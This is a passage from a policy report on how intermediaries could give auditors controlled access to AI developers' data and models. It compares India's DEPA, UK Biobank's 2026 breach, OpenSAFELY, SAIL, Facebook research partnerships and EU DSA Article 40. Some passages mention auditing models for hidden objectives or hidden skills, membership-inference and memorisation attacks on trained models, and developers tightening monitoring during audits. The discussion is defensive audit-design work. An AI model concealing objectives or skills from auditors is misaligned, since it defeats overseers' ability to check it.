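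Samyog also has a harder job than an account aggregator, because it has to approve the software that will handle the data. It can do this without seeing any of the bank's customer data, but its staff or advisers have to understand the code. An intermediary for AI audits would need at least that much technical skill.

A second system, DEPA for AI Training, is at an earlier stage. India's technology ministry released a draft handbook for it on 30 October 2026. According to Business Standard's *India proposes framework to unlock data for AI training, protect privacy* (2026), the system is meant for large sets of records without names, held by hospitals, banks and public agencies, rather than the individual records that customers share through account aggregators. It combines a data exchange platform, electronic contracts, secure computing environments, and differential privacy, which adds random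 noise so that no single person's record has much effect on the result.

iSPIRT illustrates this with three drug companies that have each tested a treatment for the same rare disease. None has enough patients to train a good model alone. Each patient agreed to share data only with the company running that trial, and many are now impossible to contact. The companies sign electronic contracts that state what each will contribute and how the others may use it. They upload encrypted data to a clean room, which decrypts it only after checking that everyone has met the conditions. The clean room trains a model on the combined data, and only the model and the logs come out.

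The companies agree among themselves without involving the patients, who rely on differential privacy and the clean room for protection. DEPA for AI Training therefore departs much further from the account aggregators than Private Inferencing does. Private Inferencing can still require the customer's consent, and it adds a way to enforce it.

The training system could make some audits easier. Auditors can inspect its records of which datasets went into a model, who signed the contracts and how much privacy protection each training run used up. Similar records would help auditors of frontier models, but the system has them only for models trained inside it, and the leading developers have already trained theirs elsewhere.

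### The argument over the handbook

The draft quickly drew criticism, and one dispute is over consent. In a reply summarising the criticism, iSPIRT argues that consent gives a company permission but does little to protect the person. People click "I agree" without reading, and researchers have extracted real names and phone numbers from models trained on data whose owners had supposedly consented. Revoking consent doesn't help much either, because removing one person's influence from a trained model may require retraining it from scratch.

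These are good reasons to add technical protections, but weaker reasons to do without consent. A patient might object to helping a particular company even if nobody could identify them in the model, and differential privacy doesn't address that objection. iSPIRT does accept that developers must obtain consent where the law requires it, and says that this consent should be meaningful.

The critics also doubted that the system was new, pointing to Finland's health data authority, the English health service's secure data environments, and a brain tumour project led by Penn Medicine, in which hospitals trained a model together without pooling their scans. iSPIRT admits the components are old but claims the benefit comes from combining them under a common standard. The 71 institutions in the tumour project spent years negotiating legal agreements and connecting their computers. Standard contracts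 and software might have spared them this work. iSPIRT's answer seems fair, though the time saving is still a prediction.

A third complaint is that the handbook benefits institutions and developers while overlooking the people whose data they use. iSPIRT responds that "data collaboratives", organisations that would pool data and bargain over its price, could give individuals collective bargaining power and a share of the proceeds. But an earlier post by iSPIRT's volunteers says most of these would likely be for-profit businesses that sign agreements with the institutions holding the data and pass payments on to those institutions. A hospital could share the money with its patients, but nothing in iSPIRT's description requires it to. The critics seem more persuasive on this point.

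A for-profit collaborative would also be a questionable model for an audit intermediary. It earns money when data providers and developers keep doing business through it, so it has a reason to avoid offending either. If developers paid intermediaries to arrange their audits and could switch between them, they might favor the one that gave auditors the access least likely to cause them trouble.

iSPIRT's descriptions also put no duty on a hospital to sign a contract with anyone. When India's designers moved from customers' bank records to institutions' own datasets, they gave up the legal compulsion that had made the account aggregators work. The handbook itself lists, among the reasons data stays locked up, that institutions often expect sharing to cost them more than it brings in. Clean rooms and payments can change that calculation for a hospital. They do much less for an AI developer whose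 main worry is that the auditor will find something wrong.

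## What is the track record of trusted research environments?

Unlike an account aggregator, a trusted research environment never hands over the data. Researchers usually log in remotely to work on it. This seems a better starting point for AI audits, because developers say their main fear is that their secrets will leak. Health researchers have worked this way for many years, with a lot of success and one very public failure in 2026.

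### The Five Safes

Operators of these environments usually organise their safeguards under five headings, known as the Five Safes. The UK's Office for National Statistics published an early version, with four headings, in 2003. The table shows how UK Biobank, a charity that holds health and genetic data on about 500,000 British volunteers, applied the headings when it first opened to researchers in 2012. The table is based on a report by UK Biobank's oversight committee (2026).

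| Heading | Question | UK Biobank's original answer |
|---|---|---|
| Safe projects | Is this a proper use of the data? | It approved only health research in the public interest |
| Safe people | Can these researchers be trusted? | It vetted every researcher |
| Safe settings | Could someone steal or misuse the data where researchers work on it? | A contract obliged the researchers' institution to keep the data secure |
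| Safe data | Could the records identify anyone? | It removed names, addresses and other identifying details |
| Safe outputs | Could the results identify anyone? | It reviewed the researchers' publications |

The headings are loose enough to cover very different levels of protection. On this reading, a university's promise to look after a file counts as a safe setting, just as a locked-down computer does. Reviewing publications can catch a table that reveals too much, but not a copy of the records on a researcher's laptop.

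In March 2026, the campaign group medConfidential complained in *Annex 4 UK Biobank* (2026) that UK Biobank claimed to run a trusted research environment "seemingly without output checking". It added that nobody independent had assessed whether the environment satisfied the Five Safes.

### From application to published result

Before a university team can use UK Biobank data to study whether night shifts raise the risk of diabetes, the university must show a record of health research and must be in a country that is not under British, American or EU sanctions. UK Biobank staff check each researcher's background. The team then describes its project, explains why the project is in the public interest, and says what kind of data it needs. UK Biobank's access committee decides whether to grant access, with advice from an outside ethics centre, and can send difficult cases to an ethics committee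 or a panel of participants.

If the committee approves the project, the university signs a standard three-year contract that it can't negotiate. The researchers take a compulsory course and log in to a cloud platform that holds the data and the software for analysing it. They can look at individual records with the names removed and follow up anything odd.

When the team wants to take out a table for its paper, a person or a program will check it for information about individuals before releasing it, under a system UK Biobank is now introducing. The team must publish its findings and return its results so that others can use them. UK Biobank then compares the publications with the approved plan and checks that the authors include the registered researchers.

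UK Biobank requires researchers to publish their findings, whereas embedded evaluators at OpenAI accept limits on what they can publish. UK Biobank has less reason to restrict publication because a finding that night shifts cause diabetes, for example, would not harm it.

### How two harmless tables can reveal one person

Output checking is harder than it sounds because a table that is harmless by itself may reveal personal information when combined with another. For example, if one researcher publishes the number of adults with depression in a village, and another publishes the same figure for adults under 90 on the same date, subtracting the second from the first gives the number aged 90 or over with depression. If few people that old live in the village, this could reveal someone's diagnosis.

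| Group | Residents | Residents with depression |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 18 and over | 212 | 13 |
| Aged 18 to 89 | 211 | 12 |

Neither row contains a very small number, so a reviewer who saw only one of them would probably approve it. But subtracting the second row from the first shows that the village's only resident aged 90 or over, whom the neighbours will be able to identify, has depression.

UK Biobank advises researchers to merge small categories, leave out very small numbers, and round the rest to a multiple of five or more. Rounding to the nearest five turns both 212 and 211 into 210, which hides that only one resident is so old. But it turns 13 into 15 and 12 into 10. A neighbour who already knows that the village has only one 90-year-old can still work out that this person has depression, because nobody else could have caused the difference.

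A careful reviewer therefore has to consider what other projects have already released, perhaps years earlier, and what readers might know from other sources. This takes time, and UK Biobank estimated that checking every output by hand would require more than 80 full-time staff.

### Three designs

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke et al., 2026) cites two British health services, OpenSAFELY and the SAIL Databank, among its examples of environments that work at scale and still allow useful analysis. The two differ in how much a researcher can see.

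A team led from the University of Oxford built OpenSAFELY in 2020 to study COVID-19. Researchers who use it never see the patient records. They write an analysis program and test it on made-up patient records. OpenSAFELY then runs the program on family doctors' records, which stay in the data centres of the companies that already store them. Researchers receive only summary results, after reviewers have cleared them. The first major study covered 17 million adults and came out within months of the start of the pandemic.

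OpenSAFELY also keeps a public log of every program that runs on the real data. If a researcher tried twenty analyses and reported only the most exciting one, anyone could find out. A similar log could be published after an AI audit.

The SAIL Databank, at Swansea University in Wales, lets approved researchers view individual records, with names removed, on a remote desktop but not download them. It also divides the intermediary's work between two organisations, so that neither holds both the patients' identities and their medical details. A hospital that contributes data sends the medical details to Swansea and the names and addresses to a separate health service body, which replaces them with codes. An independent panel that includes members of the public reviews proposals. This arrangement is close to the separation of duties that Ofcom and OpenMined recommend, and it has been in routine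 use since long before anyone proposed it for AI.

At first, UK Biobank let approved researchers download its data, and by mid-2024 it had supplied copies to more than 4,000 projects. It originally built a cloud platform because the genomes of all 500,000 participants were too large to download, not to protect privacy. The medical charity Wellcome paid £20 million to set up the platform, which opened to all researchers in September 2021. Downloads of other data continued for nearly three more years, until UK Biobank required almost everyone to use the platform in 2024.

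The research has been very productive. An earlier count in UKRI's *World’s largest genetic project unveils incredible new data* gave more than 30,000 registered researchers from over 90 countries, and more than 9,000 peer-reviewed papers. But much of that work relied on downloaded copies, so these figures are weak evidence of how productive researchers are when they can't download the data.

### Copies that had already left

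UK Biobank has had two separate security problems, and it's easy to confuse them. The older one concerns data that researchers downloaded with permission.

About 1,500 institutions downloaded data before the change in 2024. The contract requires them to delete it when a project ends, but by June 2026 about 700 had not confirmed deletion. About 1,200 projects were still entitled to keep their copies in April 2026, the last of them until April 2027.

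Most known exposures of these copies were accidents. Journals often ask researchers to publish the code behind their results, and some researchers posted participants' data along with it. Between July and December 2025, UK Biobank sent 80 legal notices to the code-sharing site GitHub asking it to remove such material, according to The Next Web.

After the *Guardian* reported on these exposures in March 2026, UK Biobank's chief executive, Rory Collins, told participants that there was no evidence of anyone "being unwillingly identified" in 14 years (Collins 2026). This is only partly reassuring, because a person who recognised a neighbour in the data would have no reason to tell UK Biobank, and its oversight committee accepts that a determined person could identify someone by combining the data with public information.

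### Data exported from inside

UK Biobank learned of the second problem on 14 April 2026, when an anonymous researcher warned it that participants' records were for sale on Xianyu, a Chinese second-hand marketplace owned by Alibaba. Staff found more than 160 listings that mentioned UK Biobank or similar resources. Most offered either help with analysis or statistics that were already public, but three appeared to offer real records. One of the three advertised data on all 500,000 participants, including their diagnoses. Alibaba removed the listings, and UK Biobank believes that nobody bought the data.

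UK Biobank also believes that these records came from inside its platform. Since August 2024, it had marked its own data files there as non-downloadable. But researchers need to take out their results, so the platform still let them download files they had created. A user could copy participants' records into a new file, call it a result, and download it. Compulsory training covered the rules against this, but no person or program checked the file's contents.

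Vetting researchers didn't help much either. In two of the three cases, the hospital involved said that someone not registered on the project had used a registered colleague's account. UK Biobank has introduced multi-factor login, but that does little to stop a colleague who is willing to share access.

Monitoring did not catch the sellers either. The company that runs the platform reports suspicious downloads only after they happen, and UK Biobank's internet searches missed the listings. A risk expert hired by the oversight committee concluded that UK Biobank might never have found out without the anonymous email. Staff traced the data quickly once they had samples, because the coded identifiers matched those supplied to particular projects.

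Some of this account may change, because it depends heavily on what the hospitals told UK Biobank. The third case also remains confusing, since a screenshot in the listing pointed to one hospital's project and the dataset itself to another's. The committee was not fully independent, as its chair also led UK Biobank's audit and risk committee and its secretary was the charity's general counsel. But its report is too critical of UK Biobank to read like a whitewash.

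UK Biobank knew before the breach that it lacked output checking. In 2025 it had agreed with the government and NHS England, which runs the health service in England, that family doctors' records would not go onto the platform until output checking was in place. It was already buying an automated system when the breach happened. NHS England could insist on the check because it could still withhold the records, whereas the 500,000 participants had handed over their data years before.

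### Seven months of disruption

UK Biobank suspended the platform on 23 April at the government's request, and Murray told Parliament about the incident the same day (*Minister of State statement to the House of Commons*, 2026). More than 28,000 researchers received notice of the suspension, which cut off running analyses. Some researchers warned that they would miss thesis deadlines or funded milestones.

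The first notice predicted that access would return in early May. *UKB-RAP* (Collins, 2026) later announced a phased reopening from September. At first, researchers could work on the platform but not take out results. A limited manual check would follow later in the year, and an automated one by early 2027. Each project would get six extra months.

The September estimate was also too optimistic. According to UK Biobank's *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?*, the date depended on outside security experts and on the public bodies that supply health records. By 22 October a security company had cleared the platform, but UK Biobank was still waiting for those bodies and the government, according to the Chinese news outlet Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026). The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026), a notice for an event on 16 December, describes a staged reopening.

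A research environment concentrates risk, because one breach can stop everybody's work for months. But it also lets the operator shut off access. UK Biobank allowed about half an hour to shut its platform, and it has no such control over the copies of its data at 1,500 institutions. It can now use the platform to get overdue copies deleted, because it will readmit only institutions that have confirmed those deletions.

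An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre called the end of participant-level downloads the most important change, because it fixes a weakness "built on trust". That seems right about the old copies, but the platform also relied on trust for as long as nobody checked what left it. The Department of Health and Social Care's new guidance, *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026), focuses on the Five Safes, according to the Progress Educational Trust (2026). UK Biobank already claimed to follow them, so the guidance will achieve more if somebody outside each organisation checks whether the organisation follows them.

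### Models trained inside

Output checking becomes much harder when the result is a trained AI model. A reviewer can read a table but not millions of weights, and some models contain personal data. A nearest-neighbour model, for example, classifies a new patient by finding the most similar patients in its training data, so it includes their records. A neural network can also memorise some of its training data, though it doesn't store a list of records. UK Biobank's oversight committee saw a "reasonable prospect" that someone could prompt a model to reproduce participants' records.

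A model can also reveal private information about people without reproducing its training data. Suppose a hospital trains a model on its HIV patients' records to predict which drug will suit them. Models are often more confident about cases that were in their training data. Someone who entered a neighbour's details and got an unusually confident answer could guess that the neighbour's record was in the training data, and therefore that the neighbour has HIV. Researchers call this a membership inference attack.

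The British project GRAIMATTER drew up recommendations in 2022 for releasing trained models from research environments, and another, SACRO, developed software in 2023 to help reviewers with their checks. Researchers can choose types of model and settings that memorise less, or use differential privacy to add noise during training. Reviewers can attack the finished model to see whether they can tell who was in the training data. If the risk is still too high, the environment can keep the model and let outsiders send it questions, which is a form of structured access.

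The tools from SACRO (semi-automated checking of research outputs) also compare ordinary tables with a set of rules and flag the doubtful ones, but a person still makes the final decision. These methods are useful but can't prove that a model is safe to release, because a better attack might succeed where one has failed. Auditors have the same difficulty when they look for a hidden skill.

These reviewers are doing a small AI audit, under far better conditions than most auditors of frontier models have. They can have the weights and the training data, and the model doesn't leave the environment until they approve it.

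### A proposal for hazardous biological data

Most trusted research environments protect the people their data describes. Bloomfield and colleagues want to use them for data that is dangerous in itself, which is closer to the problem with a frontier model. They worry that information about viruses could help train AI models to design more harmful ones. Some evidence supports this. Developers left certain viral data out of the training data for two biology models, ESM3 and Evo 2, and found that the models did worse on tasks involving those viruses. When some of Bloomfield's co-authors trained Evo 2 further on viruses that infect humans, it got better at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus would evade immunity.

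The proposal sorts newly created data into five levels.

| Level | Kind of data | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nearly all biological data | None required |
| 1 | General data on viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Access logs, monitoring, limits on how much a user can download |
| 2 | Data on traits such as how animal viruses cross between species | Checks on identity, hardware keys, hidden marks that help trace leaks |
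| 3 | Data on how human viruses spread, cause disease or resist treatment | Approval of each use, inside a trusted research environment |
| 4 | Data on variants more dangerous than the natural virus | Advance screening and the strictest environment, including facial recognition |

An environment for the most hazardous data would block incoming internet connections, control which software users install, and prevent anyone from exporting the raw weights of a model trained on that data. Reviewers would screen outputs for dangerous sequences and instructions as well as personal information. An AI audit would need a similar check for outputs that explain how to defeat a model's safeguards.

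The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) uses committees of its own staff to control access to human genetic data. The committees can take months to decide, according to Bloomfield and colleagues, and scientists have complained that some decisions seem arbitrary or aimed at unpopular research. Appealing a decision is difficult or impossible.

Bloomfield and colleagues propose instead that an independent board write clear rules that bind private laboratories as well as publicly funded ones. Researchers would get a decision by a guaranteed deadline and could appeal to a neutral body. They want whoever enforces the rules to be neither hostile to scientists nor a funder of their work. Apollo Research had neither a guaranteed deadline nor a neutral body to appeal to in its dispute with OpenAI.

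This is only a proposal, and its examples come from health research environments, which Bloomfield and colleagues concede haven't handled large AI training runs. One example is the health data platform DNAnexus, whose software UK Biobank uses. The breach resulted more from a missing check than from a fault in the software, so it doesn't discredit the idea, but it shows that an organisation can buy a good platform and still not have a secure environment.

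### Putting a frontier model inside

A research environment for AI audits would need much more computing power than one that holds patient records. Running a frontier model takes a large amount of specialised computing, and fine-tuning it can take more. Bloomfield and colleagues expect that even their biological models may require special computing clusters or partnerships with the largest cloud companies. An audit environment would therefore probably sit in a data centre belonging to the developer or its cloud supplier. Somebody would have to stop the data centre's owner from watching the auditor or interfering with the audit, perhaps by using hardware that isolates the work.

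The best design depends on the audit. OpenSAFELY's approach would suit a fixed test, such as measuring how often a model refuses harmful requests, because the auditor can write the whole program in advance. An auditor looking for a hidden objective in a model would do better with something like SAIL, where the user can explore freely and reviewers check only what the user wants to take out.

Letting auditors explore is safer for some secrets than for others. The weights of a frontier model can fill hundreds of gigabytes, so a strict limit on the size of outputs would make them much harder to steal. Such a limit would have been less useful to UK Biobank, since a few facts about each of 500,000 people take up no more space than a few photographs. No output check can stop an auditor from remembering a training method, so a developer would still need confidentiality agreements and rules about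 where auditors may work next.

Reviewers would also find audit results harder to judge than health statistics. They would have to read transcripts, descriptions of training and explanations of why a safeguard failed, with no equivalent of a rule about small numbers. The subtraction problem would remain. If one report said that a developer used a fifth of a model's computing for reinforcement learning, and a second gave the amount, anyone could multiply by five to find the total. A reviewer would notice this only if they knew about both reports. However, auditors would produce far fewer reports than UK Biobank's tens of thousands of users do.

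The most important difference between UK Biobank and an AI developer is their stake in the results. UK Biobank exists to spread the use of its data, and it mistakenly released too much. A developer that reviewed audit results would be more likely to withhold results that should be released. So the reviewers should not work for the developer, and they need the authority to release a passage over its objections.

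A developer could reasonably have the power to pause an audit immediately after a leak, provided that someone else decides when it resumes. A suspension as long as UK Biobank's would last longer than any current embedded assessment.

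## What happened when social media companies opened data to researchers?

Unlike UK Biobank, a social media company may regret opening its data, for instance if researchers find that its feed spreads lies. Social media is therefore the closest test so far of mediated access when the company holding the data is also under scrutiny, as in an audit of an AI developer. Researchers first sought social media data through private agreements and more recently through the law.

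Companies can withdraw access that they give voluntarily. Boutopoulou (2026), in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, notes that Twitter, now X, ended its free research interface for academics in 2023. Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used transparency tool, in 2024.

### Social Science One

In April 2018, soon after the Cambridge Analytica scandal broke, Facebook agreed to share data through an academic broker called Social Science One. Its founders were Harvard political scientist Gary King and Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily.

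*A New Model for Industry–Academic Partnerships* (King and Persily, 2019) describes a design in which a company gives a commission of respected scholars access to all its relevant information and systems. In return, the scholars promise confidentiality and give up the right to publish research based on what they see. The commission decides which topics and datasets are worth studying, and other academics apply to study them. Charitable foundations fund the research, and the academics can publish without the company's approval.

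A commission that can look around inside the company can request material that an ordinary auditor wouldn't know to ask for. OpenAI's embedded assessors have no one to do this for them.

But the commission had no power to make Facebook release the data. The founders had expected the preparation to take about two months. By August 2019 Facebook had still not provided the data, and the foundations threatened to withdraw. Facebook released the main dataset in February 2020, 22 months after the plan became public.

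*Unprecedented Facebook URLs Dataset Now Available For Academic Research* (Price, 2020) reproduces the announcement of a dataset that covered 38 million web links and contained more than 10 trillion numbers. According to the announcement, Facebook processed about an exabyte (a billion gigabytes) of raw data to produce it. For each link, researchers could look up roughly how many people had viewed, clicked or shared it, broken down by characteristics such as age and country.

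Facebook had added random noise to the numbers to protect users' privacy, so they were only rough. Suppose 30 people in a group clicked on a link, and the noise typically moves a count by 40 in either direction. The published figure could easily be 70 or minus 10, so researchers could learn almost nothing about that link from it. But random errors partly cancel out when a researcher adds up many counts. Over 10,000 such links, the true total is 300,000 clicks and the typical error is about 4,000 (40 times the square root of 10,000), or just over 1%. Researchers could therefore study broad patterns, but not small groups or obscure links.

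Even totals can reveal information about individuals, as the two tables about depression in a village show, so there was a reason to add some noise. Some critics still saw the noise as a pretext, since the links were public and the dataset contained only totals. Outsiders had no easy way to tell how much of the noise was necessary.

Facebook also left out every link that fewer than 100 users had shared publicly. This removed a lot of obscure material but kept popular news stories, so news looked more common on Facebook than it was. *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data* (Allen et al., 2021) compared the dataset with a smaller representative sample and found that the dataset overstated the share of news, including fake news, by as much as a factor of four. Researchers at least knew about the cut-off and could try to allow for it.

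### Half the users were missing

Researchers did not know that the American data Facebook gave them left out everyone with no detectable political leanings, or about half of its users in the country. Facebook announced the omission on 10 September 2021. Alba (2021), in *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers*, reported that academics had already used the data in numerous studies of misinformation.

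People who ignore politics probably see and share less political misinformation. Suppose that 10 of 50 politically active users click on a false story, and 2 of 50 politically inactive users do. The true rate is 12%, but a researcher with data on only the active users would calculate 20%. Allen's team, whose study had come out a few weeks earlier, had to redo its analysis with corrected data.

Fabio Giglietto, a researcher at the University of Urbino in Italy, found the problem. According to ETCentric's *Facebook Apologizes for Providing Researchers Flawed Data*, he noticed that the dataset didn't match information about top posts that Facebook had published in August. Facebook blamed a technical error. That is believable, since a company that wanted to look good would be unlikely to leave out its less political users. But if an honest mistake of this size could go unnoticed for a year and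 a half, a smaller, deliberate omission would be very hard to catch.

Persily, who had already left Social Science One, called the error "a fundamental breach of promises Facebook made to the research community", as quoted in Slashdot's *Facebook Admits It Sent Misinformation Researchers Flawed Data*. He concluded that governments would have to force companies to build secure systems for sharing data with outsiders.

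The law could help when companies refuse to share data, but somebody would still have to check the data they supply. Giglietto could check Facebook's data only because the company happened to publish a second set of figures. An intermediary could make such checks routine. It could compare the number of users in a dataset with the number the company reports to investors, or ask volunteers for their own records and see whether the dataset includes them. It would have to look for the volunteers' records before anyone added noise to the data, because noise is meant to make individual records impossible to find.

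The same method should work for AI audits. An auditor could send a chatbot 200 unusual questions from ordinary accounts and later search for them in the logs the developer provides. If only 120 turned up, the developer would have to explain what had happened to the other 80. There might be an innocent explanation, such as a rule that deletes logs after a month.

In *Alternatives to Social Science One*, Levi and Rajala (2020) considered King and Persily's kind of broker reasonable for highly sensitive data about individuals but not necessarily for other types of data.

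### The 2020 election studies

For the 2020 American presidential election, Facebook instead had academics work directly with its own researchers, without a broker. On the recommendation of King and Persily, it asked Natalie Jomini Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University to assemble the team, which had 17 members. None took money from the company, which Tucker considered "crucial to our independence", according to Kurt Wagner's 2020 report for Bloomberg.

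The academics and Facebook's researchers chose the questions together and registered their plans in advance. The academics had the final say over the published text, and Facebook had agreed not to block any findings. The Annenberg School for Communication's *Annenberg Faculty and Alumni Lead Efforts To Understand How Facebook and Instagram Impact Democratic Processes* describes this as "no-strings-attached access". The major restriction was that only Facebook's employees could handle the raw data, so the academics had to trust them to extract it correctly, as the users of the Social Science One dataset had done. Software like OpenMined's might have let the academics run their own code without seeing anyone's records.

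In the experiments, the team changed what consenting users saw. Some got a chronological feed instead of one arranged by the algorithm, for example, and others stopped seeing posts their friends had reshared. The first four papers appeared in *Science* and *Nature* in July 2023, almost three years after the project began. CSMaP's *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), an announcement by Tucker's research centre, says that the algorithms strongly influenced what people saw, but that changing them did not sway participants' political attitudes.

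Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin followed the work throughout as an independent observer. He judged the studies rigorous and trustworthy, but wrote that the project was "not a model for future industry academy collaborations" because it had "independence by permission from Meta". Tech Policy Press' *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* quotes both conclusions in an interview with him. One of his reasons was that outsiders don't know enough about Meta's systems to know what they are missing, and Meta has little incentive to tell them.

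The academics largely agreed. They told Times Higher Education that the project had shown the value of this kind of access, but warned against basing future collaborations on permission (*Is Facebook election project a model for research on big tech?*, 2023). Most AI audits in 2026 also depend on the company's permission, although the 17 academics had more freedom to publish than OpenAI's embedded assessors do.

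That freedom proved useful when Meta described the results. Its president of global affairs, Nick Clegg, presented them as evidence that the company's platforms were not to blame for polarisation. Several of the researchers, Wagner and officials at *Science* objected that Meta was overstating or mischaracterising some findings, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. Meta also asked *Science* to add a question mark to its headline, "Wired to Split", and the journal declined. Because the papers were public, readers could judge the dispute for themselves.

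A more serious challenge came in 2024. One of the papers had found that Facebook's algorithm was not a major driver of misinformation during the election. An article on the website Information for Practice notes that this was surprising after almost a decade of evidence to the contrary. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts pointed out that Meta had made emergency changes to the algorithm during the experiment to reduce misinformation. The study had therefore compared a chronological feed with a normal feed that contained less misinformation than usual. The original team replied that its results might have been different under another algorithm but still held for the period it had studied.

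Both sides seem to be right, but readers who wanted to know about Facebook in ordinary times did not find out. An AI developer could similarly tighten its monitoring for the few weeks of an audit. An access agreement should therefore require the developer to disclose any changes made to the system during the audit, and perhaps for some time before it.

Munger argues in *What did we learn about political communication from the Meta2020 partnership?* that platforms change so fast that nobody can repeat these experiments, so regulation should compel the companies to measure and disclose their own effects. This would be quicker than waiting three years for a paper, but the companies would be measuring themselves, so outsiders would still need some access to check the results.

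### A legal right to the data

The European Union has gone furthest in requiring data access by law instead of leaving it to companies' permission. Article 40 of its Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to give researchers data for studying "systemic risks", such as threats to elections or public health. The requirement applies to services that at least 10% of the EU's population, or about 45 million people, use each month. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the Act (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

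Under Article 40, researchers ask the platform directly for public data, such as posts that anyone can read. They apply to a national regulator for data that only the company can see, such as the results of its own tests of new features. The second route opened on 29 October 2025, when the Commission's detailed rules, known as the delegated act, took effect.

The regulator of the country where the platform is based decides on applications for data access. This is usually Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, which is responsible for 15 of the 25 services counted in its *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025).

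| Step | Who acts | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Apply, either to the platform's regulator or to the one in the researcher's own country, which gives a non-binding opinion | Researcher | None set |
| Vet the researcher and the project, and send the platform a "reasoned request" | The platform's regulator | 80 working days |
| Ask for changes to the request | Platform | 15 days |
| Rule on the changes | The platform's regulator | 15 days |
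| Try mediation, if the platform still objects | Platform and regulator | Up to 65 working days |
| Provide the data | Platform | By the date in the request |

The platform can ask for changes to the request only if it doesn't have the data, or if sharing the data would seriously endanger its security or its confidential information, especially trade secrets. It must also suggest another way to meet the researcher's need. Under the delegated act, published on EUR-Lex, the regulator may consult independent experts and isn't bound by the platform's view of how researchers should get access. The platform can also challenge the request in court.

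AI developers raise the same objections as platforms, but platforms have to defend theirs to a regulator. Ireland's regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, could rule within 15 days on a dispute like the one between Apollo Research and OpenAI. Ireland's amended Broadcasting Act requires a platform to provide access once the regulator has issued a request.

### The first requests

In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe one of the first applications. Their team, two computer scientists and a lawyer from two Dutch universities, wanted to study how paid influencers and live streams promoted candidates on TikTok during Romania's 2024 presidential election. They asked for public posts that were hard to collect and for private material, such as reports of harmful content and TikTok's internal guidelines for moderators.

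The researchers applied on 28 October 2025, the day the application website opened, and received a refusal on 19 February 2026. They had failed to meet five of the seven conditions. Among other things, they had not proved that they were independent of commercial interests, could keep the data secure and needed everything they had asked for. They all worked full time at universities, but they had also not proved that they qualified as researchers, because their documents were not in an official language of the Irish regulator.

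TikTok had no part in this refusal, because the law had moved the decision from the company to a regulator that was strict, new to the job and short of resources. Goanta and Iamnitchi don't object to the strictness, since the data concerns some of Europe's most sensitive problems. They accept that they applied too early, before most of the official guidance existed, and advise others to involve their university's lawyers and security staff from the start. This advice is sensible, but small research groups will find it hard to follow.

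Regulators had received 49 applications for data access by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) reports that no researcher had yet obtained any data. Regulators had still not approved any applications by mid-September, according to a conference talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS, reported in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026).

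Tech Policy Press' *Time to Deliver* had calculated that the process should take at most 175 working days, or nearly nine months. An application submitted on the first day should therefore have led to data by about July. Weller's talk suggests that applications take longer because regulators send them back for several rounds of changes before considering approval. If the deadline covers only the last round, it does little to prevent these delays.

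Even nine months would be a long time for an AI audit, because a developer may have replaced the model by then. A regulator could save much of that time by vetting auditors once, in advance. When a request came in, it could then focus on deciding whether that request was justified.

Researchers also have trouble knowing what to request. Platforms must publish catalogues of their data, but Weller called these underdeveloped and superficial. *Regulating a floating signifier* (Annabell, 2026) points out that neither the Act nor the delegated act defines "data", which lets companies interpret it as ready-made sets of anonymous totals. A law on AI audits would need to define "training data" for the same reason, since the term might or might not include discarded data and the instructions for filtering it.

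### Enforcement

The Commission has been more active on public data. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, the first fine under the Act, partly for failing to give researchers public data. Mason Hayes & Curran's *The DSA Two Years On* lists two other reasons, X's misleading blue check marks and its poor archive of advertisements, so it is unclear how much of the fine was for X's treatment of researchers. Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA* says that X set restrictive conditions, delayed its reviews and tightly limited how much data researchers could collect. The decision established that platforms may not use prices to restrict research, and that they may not forbid researchers to collect public data with their own software.

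Researchers can sometimes go to court themselves to get data. On 17 February 2026, a Berlin court ordered X to give the nonprofit Democracy Reporting International unlimited access to its public data until the end of June to study risks to the Hungarian elections (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026, *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data*). An order like this can be more useful to a researcher than fining the company, because it supplies the data while it still matters.

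Platforms still differ widely in how often they grant researchers access. According to Bruns, a tracker run by the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin, based on researchers' own reports, shows X rejecting about three-quarters of applications and TikTok approving about three-quarters. The applications may differ in quality, but a gap this large suggests that much depends on the company's attitude. In October 2025, the European Commission provisionally found that both Meta and TikTok were making it too hard for researchers to get public data. On 30 November 2026, it accepted binding commitments from Meta on reports of illegal content and users' complaints. The announcement, *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA*, does not mention researchers.

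In August 2026, the Commission added ChatGPT, as a search engine, to its list of very large services. Researchers who study systemic risks may soon be able to use Article 40 to request OpenAI's private data through a regulator, although nobody has tested how far this access extends. A request for records of how people use ChatGPT seems more likely to succeed than a request for its weights.

### The intermediary that Europe did not create

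In 2022, the data access working group of the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), an EU-funded network that studies disinformation, proposed an independent intermediary that would certify researchers and review their projects, so that neither the platforms nor the government would have to. That year, large platforms promised in the EU's voluntary code on disinformation to help develop and pay for such a body.

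In October 2023, EDMO began a pilot to test how Article 40 might work in practice. One of its recommendations was to let researchers update their applications, which might have spared Goanta and Iamnitchi a refusal over the language of their documents. But the delegated act left the vetting and the final decision with the regulators. They can consult experts, but no intermediary is guaranteed a role.

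It made sense to keep the decision with a public authority, because a platform could ignore a private body's ruling, and a body that depended on platforms for money might hesitate to rule against them. But a regulator with few technical staff is not well equipped to help researchers prepare applications or to notice that a dataset is missing half its users. EDMO's body could have done those jobs without making the final decision, preferably with funding that the platforms could not withdraw.

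## Can an auditor examine a model without being able to copy it?

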